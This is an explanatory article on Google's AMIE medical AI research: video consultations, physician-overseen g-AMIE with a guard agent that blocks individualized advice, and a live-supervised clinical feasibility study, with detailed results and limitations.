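- The Planner, a successor to the Mx Agent of the disease-management version, updates the case records and a list of goals, such as asking when a pain began, at most once every ten seconds.
- The Perception Agent studies a longer stretch of sound and video and keeps a running list of what it finds. If a patient coughs at the start of the call, the cough stays on the list after the Talker's five seconds have passed.

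The Planner's goals can include a physical examination that patients perform on themselves. AMIE may ask someone to press on their abdomen and say where it hurts, or to move a sore shoulder. In the pronator drift test, the patient holds both arms out with palms up and eyes closed. An arm that sinks and turns inward suggests weakness on that side.

### The video study

The main study used 100 new scenarios. In each, one of 15 professional actors consulted AMIE by video, AMIE by text and one of ten American primary care physicians by video, making 300 consultations. Another 20 primary care physicians served as evaluators. Every scenario had its own 20-point checklist. In a case of stomach inflammation linked to ibuprofen, for instance, the doctor earned a point for asking about painkillers and another for noticing that the patient pointed to the upper abdomen.

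| Average score | AMIE, video | AMIE, text | Physicians, video |
|---|---|---|---|
| Whole checklist | 83% | 75% | 68% |
| History taking | 86% | 85% | 78% |
| Perception and examination | 74% | 41% | 47% |
| Clinical reasoning | 90% | 87% | 76% |
| Treatment planning | 79% | 78% | 67% |
| Communication | 85% | 80% | 68% |
| Top-1 diagnostic accuracy | 91% | 90% | 77% |

AMIE's lead over the physicians on video was significant in every row. Consultations took about nine minutes for both. The difference in top-3 accuracy, 98% against 90%, was not significant.

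Video barely changed AMIE's own diagnoses. The video version's advantage over the text version was significant for perception and examination and for the checklist as a whole, but not for the other rows. Nagda and colleagues point out that a patient's history is usually enough for a diagnosis, and that they had not designed the cases to be impossible to diagnose by text. The patient actors still found video easier to use and felt better understood.

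The physicians scored low on examination partly because they tended to ask about symptoms instead of coaching the patient through movements. They may have done this because they normally examine people in person. The checklist gives credit for an examination whether or not it changes the diagnosis, and the team says researchers still need to establish which of these manoeuvres are worth the patient's time and effort.

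A pilot with 20 other scenarios gives a rough idea of how much text chat held doctors back in the earlier studies. Physicians scored 55.6% on the checklist by text, 66.7% by voice and 68.9% by video, while AMIE scored 72.4% by text and 79.7% by video. AMIE's lead was about 17 points by text and 11 by video. Physicians' clinical reasoning scores were similar by text (75.0%) and video (76.2%), so chat seems to have hurt their questioning, examination and treatment plans more than their diagnoses. These figures are only indicative because the pilot had so few cases and Gemini did the grading.

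In the main study, the physicians had to keep their cameras off because AMIE has no face, which may have made it harder for them to build trust. Palepu and Schaekermann (2026), in *Advancing AMIE towards expert-level audio-visual clinical consultations*, wrote that the actors rated AMIE favourably on rapport compared with the physicians. The paper, however, reports that the actors tended to rate the physicians higher on rapport and partnership, though not significantly. Because AMIE's voice was recognisably synthetic, neither the actors nor the evaluators were fully blinded.

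The claim of "expert-level" performance rests on a comparison with ten doctors who had an average of 4.5 years' experience after residency. The same evaluator judged all three consultations in a scenario, whereas three specialists judged each consultation in the image study. The study used only cases that an actor could perform, which ruled out skin disease. It therefore did not test whether live video helps with the rashes that multimodal AMIE had assessed from photos.

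### What the video system misses

The team also ran 500 short tests, using scenes its members had acted out and clips of real patients from YouTube and Reddit. The Talker alone scored 42%. Adding only the Perception Agent to the Talker raised the score to 58%, and the full system, which also includes the Planner, scored 59%. In longer simulated consultations, where the Planner matters more, the full system scored 87% and the Talker alone 71%.

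The system scored 88% on visible pain but only 29% on emotional state, 24% on tremor and 3% on nystagmus (rapid involuntary eye movement). These gaps don't necessarily lower the score in a staged consultation, because a patient can describe a tremor when asked. They matter more when patients don't know they have a sign, or when what they say conflicts with what the camera shows. Nagda and colleagues give the example of someone who names one medicine while holding up a bottle of another.

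In some tests, AMIE detected poor sound but did not ask the patient to fix it. During the consultations with actors, evaluators noted long silences and found that AMIE sometimes failed to advise patients about warning signs. One patient moved the left knee instead of the right, and AMIE did not notice. It could not have spoken up during the movement anyway, because it replies only to the patient's speech. Palepu and Schaekermann attribute some of the technical faults to Project Astra, the prototype Google assistant that the video system runs on.

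## Physician review before advice reaches the patient

In the studies described so far, nobody checked AMIE's advice for errors such as a missing warning or a wrong dose before the patient received it. g-AMIE leaves that advice to a physician, who can review the case at any time after the chat. Vedadi and colleagues call this asynchronous oversight.

For this to work, g-AMIE may ask about anything during the interview but must not give individualized medical advice. The team defines such advice as a diagnosis or recommendation specific to the patient. Recommendations include tests, medicines, referrals and changes of diet.

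### One case from chat to message

In one scenario, Amy Zhang, a fictional 47-year-old, has a peptic ulcer, a sore in the lining of the stomach or upper intestine. She tells g-AMIE about a burning pain after meals and two bouts of vomiting. In answer to its questions, she says she has lost two or three kilograms, has a history of acid reflux, and sometimes takes omeprazole to reduce stomach acid and ibuprofen for headaches. Once g-AMIE has a provisional list of diagnoses, which it does not show her, it asks questions to help tell them apart. It then summarises what she has said and asks whether it missed anything. Amy adds that her vomit looked like coffee grounds, which is a sign of bleeding.

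A second agent checks every reply before Amy sees it. If it finds individualized advice, it rewrites the reply, with at most three attempts so that she does not wait too long. Vedadi and colleagues added this check because a model tuned to be helpful may offer a diagnosis when a worried patient asks for one. When Amy asks whether she could have cancer, g-AMIE acknowledges her worry, says it cannot discuss specific possibilities, and explains that a doctor will review the conversation and send instructions by email.

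To test the checking agent, the team had three medical students label replies from the original AMIE. The agent's verdicts matched the labels 96% of the time, but the labels came from the two students who agreed with each other most. Agreement among all three was only 80%, so some replies are hard for people to classify too.

After the chat, another agent writes a SOAP note, a standard clinical note in four parts: what the patient reports (Subjective), measurements and test results (Objective), the likely diagnoses (Assessment) and the next steps (Plan). It also drafts a plain-language message to the patient. Amy's note lists peptic ulcer first, with stomach cancer among the alternatives. The plan is an urgent endoscopy (an examination of the stomach with a camera), acid-reducing medicine and a referral to a specialist.

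The overseeing physician reviews all this in the "clinician cockpit", a screen the team designed with ten outpatient physicians. It shows the transcript, note and message side by side. The physician can edit the note and message, and then either sends the message or asks the patient for a follow-up consultation. Amy's physician sent the message after adding a warning to go to hospital if the vomiting returned, especially with blood, severe pain or fever.

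The warning was a sensible addition, but Amy had finished the chat without it. She might have been bleeding internally, and until the physician reviewed her case, she had only the promise of an email. The physician also missed that the next steps in the final message did not include stopping ibuprofen, which can cause ulcers and make them bleed. When a clinician from one of the comparison groups interviewed the same fictional patient, the resulting plan included avoiding that class of painkillers.

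### The comparison under the same rules

Vedadi and colleagues tested the arrangement on 60 scenarios. Under British guidance, a physician assistant is expected to be able to diagnose or manage only half of the conditions independently. Actors played each scenario once with g-AMIE, once with one of 20 early-career PCPs, and once with one of 20 nurse practitioners and physician assistants (ten of each). Members of these two professions treat patients in the United States, often with some physician supervision. Like g-AMIE, the clinicians had to withhold advice during the chat and then write a note and a draft message.

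Another 20 PCPs, with a median of 12 years' experience, reviewed the cases, and 19 more rated the results. Neither the reviewers nor the raters knew who had conducted the interview.

| | g-AMIE | Early-career PCPs | Nurse practitioners and physician assistants |
|---|---|---|---|
| Withheld individualized advice | 90.0% | 71.7% | 91.7% |
| "Definitely" gave such advice | 0% | 15% | 5% |
| Top-1 diagnostic accuracy | 81.7% | 53.3% | 63.3% |
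| Message accepted, with or without edits | 93.3% | 80% | 93.3% |
| Invented or misremembered details | 12.5% | 21% | 14.3% |

The first two rows come from a five-point scale running from "definitely not" to "definitely", which is why they look inconsistent for g-AMIE. Raters were to choose "definitely" only if the clinician had named a diagnosis, test or treatment. The six g-AMIE consultations that counted as failures were less clear-cut. In one ambiguous exchange, g-AMIE told a patient that a more detailed log of blood pressure readings would be helpful. By contrast, before any supervisor had seen the case, one of the PCPs told a pregnant patient with epilepsy to have a blood test because the dose of her medicine needed adjusting.

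Stutz and Harris (2025) point out in *Enabling physician-centered oversight for AMIE* that only one person rated each case, even though raters had often disagreed in earlier work. On this measure, g-AMIE differed from the group of nurse practitioners and physician assistants by a single consultation, so they did about equally well.

An auto-rater scored the diagnoses. g-AMIE's lead over the PCPs is large, but the rules probably hurt the PCPs most. Medical schools teach doctors to form and test diagnoses as they ask questions, and PCPs normally tell patients what they think. The PCPs had no training in withholding their opinions. The nurse practitioners and physician assistants also had more years of experience than the PCPs. Stutz and Harris warn against concluding from the results that g-AMIE is superior to clinicians.

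The rates of invented or misremembered details were broadly similar. Most of g-AMIE's such errors were subtle, but some could have mattered. In one case, g-AMIE left the patient's upper right abdominal pain out of its note, then cited the supposed absence of that pain as evidence against an inflamed gallbladder.

Reviewing a g-AMIE case took about 40% less physician time than a full text consultation. No physicians in this study held full consultations, so the team took the consultation times from the first AMIE study, which had different doctors and cases. The comparison was therefore not randomised. Typing is also slower than speaking, so the saving over a spoken appointment could be smaller.

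In interviews, seven of the reviewing physicians also described editing as mentally demanding. g-AMIE's notes were much longer than the clinicians', and reviewing them took slightly more time. The physicians were trying to write for the patient, other clinicians and billing staff at once. Even so, they rated the experience as fair or better in 80% of g-AMIE cases, compared with 65% of the PCPs' cases and 75% of the nurse practitioners' and physician assistants' cases.

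### What the physicians' edits did

Review is meant to let an experienced doctor catch the AI's mistakes, so the raters judged each note before and after the physician's edits. In g-AMIE's 60 cases, the edits improved the diagnostic quality in 4, lowered it in 13 and made no difference in 43. The same reviewers improved 12 of the PCPs' cases and 10 of those from the nurse practitioners and physician assistants.

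If edits were as likely to help as to harm, a split at least as uneven as 13 to 4 would occur about 5% of the time. This is borderline evidence that editing made g-AMIE's diagnoses worse. In the management plans, edits tended to make g-AMIE's choice of tests worse and its follow-up advice better.

The raters also judged the physician's final decision on each message, and approved of it in half of the g-AMIE cases. In 43.3% they thought the physician had not edited the message appropriately, either by changing one that was already fine or by failing to make a needed change. In the remaining 6.7% they thought the conversation had not produced enough information to send a message. The physicians had accepted 93.3% of the messages, so their acceptance did not reliably indicate that other doctors would agree with what they sent.

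Vedadi and colleagues offer several explanations. One is regression to the mean, the tendency of unusually high or low scores to move towards the average when measured again. Chance may have raised some of g-AMIE's ratings and lowered some of the clinicians'. But chance errors should largely cancel out across 60 cases, and g-AMIE's cases weren't selected for their high scores. A ceiling on the scale seems more plausible, since a diagnosis with the top rating can only stay the same or fall. The review itself may also have had an effect, if physicians pulled every note towards their own standard, improving the weaker notes and damaging the stronger ones.

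The physicians had no specific training for the task, though all of them had supervised other clinicians before. The team expects that training would improve the results, which is reasonable, but the study did not test this.

The team also blames the interface's limited options. A physician could send a message or request another text consultation, but could not phone the patient, book a blood test or call an ambulance. In the interviews, physicians asked for options like these. The lack of them may well have led to some poor decisions about what to do next, but it does not easily explain why the diagnoses got worse, because physicians could edit those freely.

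The reviewers and raters may have had different ideas of a good note. Reviewers often shortened g-AMIE's notes, for example by deleting its reasons for each diagnosis. The raters had an answer key and gave credit for completeness, so they might mark down a note for cuts that a busy colleague would welcome. This probably accounts for some of the lower scores. The diagnostic ratings also did not capture some of the value of review, since a warning like the one in Amy's message does not change the diagnosis.

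### Accountability and error correction

Physician review is meant to make a licensed person responsible for the advice and to give that person a chance to correct mistakes. g-AMIE's design largely achieves the first purpose, because the patient receives the diagnosis and plan only when a physician releases them, and a physician who signs a poor plan is still accountable for it. The evidence that review corrects mistakes is much weaker.

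The team found that the physicians consistently removed invented details. But the raters also scored each case as a whole, from the interview to the final decision. On their scale, "poor" meant that the physician had left a clinically significant error uncorrected or made the wrong decision, and "fair" meant that the physician had corrected such an error and decided correctly. Twelve of the 60 g-AMIE cases scored poor or worse. Since 68.3% apparently scored good or excellent, only about seven were fair. If the scale is taken literally, the physicians handled more of the seriously flawed cases wrongly than correctly.

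The raters probably didn't apply these definitions strictly. A score of good or excellent required a correct decision by the physician, yet when asked separately about the decision, the raters approved of it in only half of the cases. The exact ratio therefore means little, but a hospital could not conclude from this study that a physician's approval makes the advice more accurate. The study also had no group in which g-AMIE's messages went out without review, so it cannot show what would have happened to patients without it.

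### Live supervision with real patients

A supervisor who watches the conversation can intervene before it ends. Brodeur, Koshy and colleagues (2026) used this arrangement with real patients at one of Beth Israel Deaconess's primary care clinics, in *A prospective clinical feasibility study of a conversational diagnostic AI*. Karthikesalingam was one of four senior authors. Schaekermann announced the study's publication in a medical journal in October 2026, in *Study in The Lancet suggests AI could improve patient-physician relationships*.

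Between April and November 2025, 100 adults chatted with AMIE up to five days before an urgent care appointment. This version ran on Gemini 2.5 without extra medical training. Unlike g-AMIE, it told patients about possible diagnoses, which it presented as topics to discuss with their doctor. A physician watched each chat through a shared screen and spoke with the patient afterwards to correct any errors. The team sent the transcript and a summary to a different clinician, who saw the patient at the appointment.

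The supervisors had to stop a chat if they saw an immediate risk of harm to the patient or others, serious distress caused by the AI, or potential for clinical harm, or if the patient asked to stop. No supervisor stopped a chat, but the preprint describes three cases in which one spoke up during or after it. One asked about symptoms to rule out an emergency, one explained when to seek emergency care, and one corrected AMIE's claim that a past operation was still to come. Live Well News' *Google's AI chatbot took medical histories from 98 real patients* (2026) instead reports corrections or additions in as many as six chats.

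Two of the three remarks in the preprint concerned emergencies, like the warning that Amy's physician added. A live supervisor can give such a warning immediately. But live supervision requires a physician for every conversation, so it cannot save the time that g-AMIE is meant to save.

None of the 100 chats was stopped, which is encouraging but does not rule out an uncommon danger. If 3% of chats needed stopping, a run of 100 without a stop would still happen about 5% of the time. The patients were also a selected group, because the team excluded emergencies, known pregnancies and mental health complaints, and required a laptop or desktop computer. Patients knew that a doctor was watching, which may have changed how they used AMIE. No patient needed emergency care, so the study did not test whether AMIE would send a real patient to hospital in time.

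Of the 100 patients, 98 attended their appointment. Eight weeks later, three physicians read these patients' records and decided on a final diagnosis for each. AMIE had listed that diagnosis first in 56% of cases, among its top three in 75% and somewhere in its list of up to seven in 90%. No diagnostic test had confirmed the final diagnosis for 52 patients. The patients' clinicians had been sent AMIE's suggestions, which may have influenced what they wrote in the records. Accuracy remained high for the 46 patients whose diagnosis a test had confirmed.

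Blinded raters found no significant difference between AMIE and the clinicians in the quality of their diagnoses or in the safety and appropriateness of their plans. They rated the clinicians' plans as more practical and better value for money. Unlike AMIE, the clinicians could examine the patient and read the medical record, and they could also use AMIE's transcript. The comparison therefore cannot show how AMIE would do against doctors who had only the information AMIE had, or how the doctors would have done without AMIE.

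All the patients in the study used AMIE. A single-arm study can show whether patients will complete the chats, what goes wrong in practice and whether any obvious danger appears. For example, clinicians reported in 16 of their 60 surveys that they had not had a chance to read AMIE's material before the appointment. They found it helpful in three-quarters of the other 44. But with no group receiving ordinary care, the study cannot show whether AMIE made appointments shorter, diagnoses better or patients healthier.

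### The next tests

Google has since begun a study with such a comparison. In February, Schaekermann and Chen (2026) announced the study with Included Health, an American healthcare provider, in *Collaborating on a nationwide randomized study of AI in real-world virtual care*. The study, then awaiting approval from an ethics board, was to recruit consenting patients across the United States and compare care involving the AI with standard practice. Schaekermann wrote in June that it had launched, and Palepu and Schaekermann later described it as ongoing but gave no results.

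According to his Google Research profile, Karthikesalingam co-founded and now leads a related Google project called AI co-clinician. Shah, Gusdorf and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Conversational Medical AI with Eyes, Ears and a Voice*, tested it over live video in May, a few months before the AMIE video study. Ten resident doctors played the patients in 20 scenarios, in 120 consultations with the system, PCPs and two other AI systems. AI co-clinician came close to the three PCPs on general measures such as the quality of its diagnoses and management plans, and matched them on triage, which means judging how urgently a patient needs care. The PCPs did better overall on the checklists written for each case, and the system was weaker at physical examination and at reasoning about particular diseases. Shah and colleagues concluded that the safest way to develop such a system is to have it support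 a doctor and patient who both stay involved.
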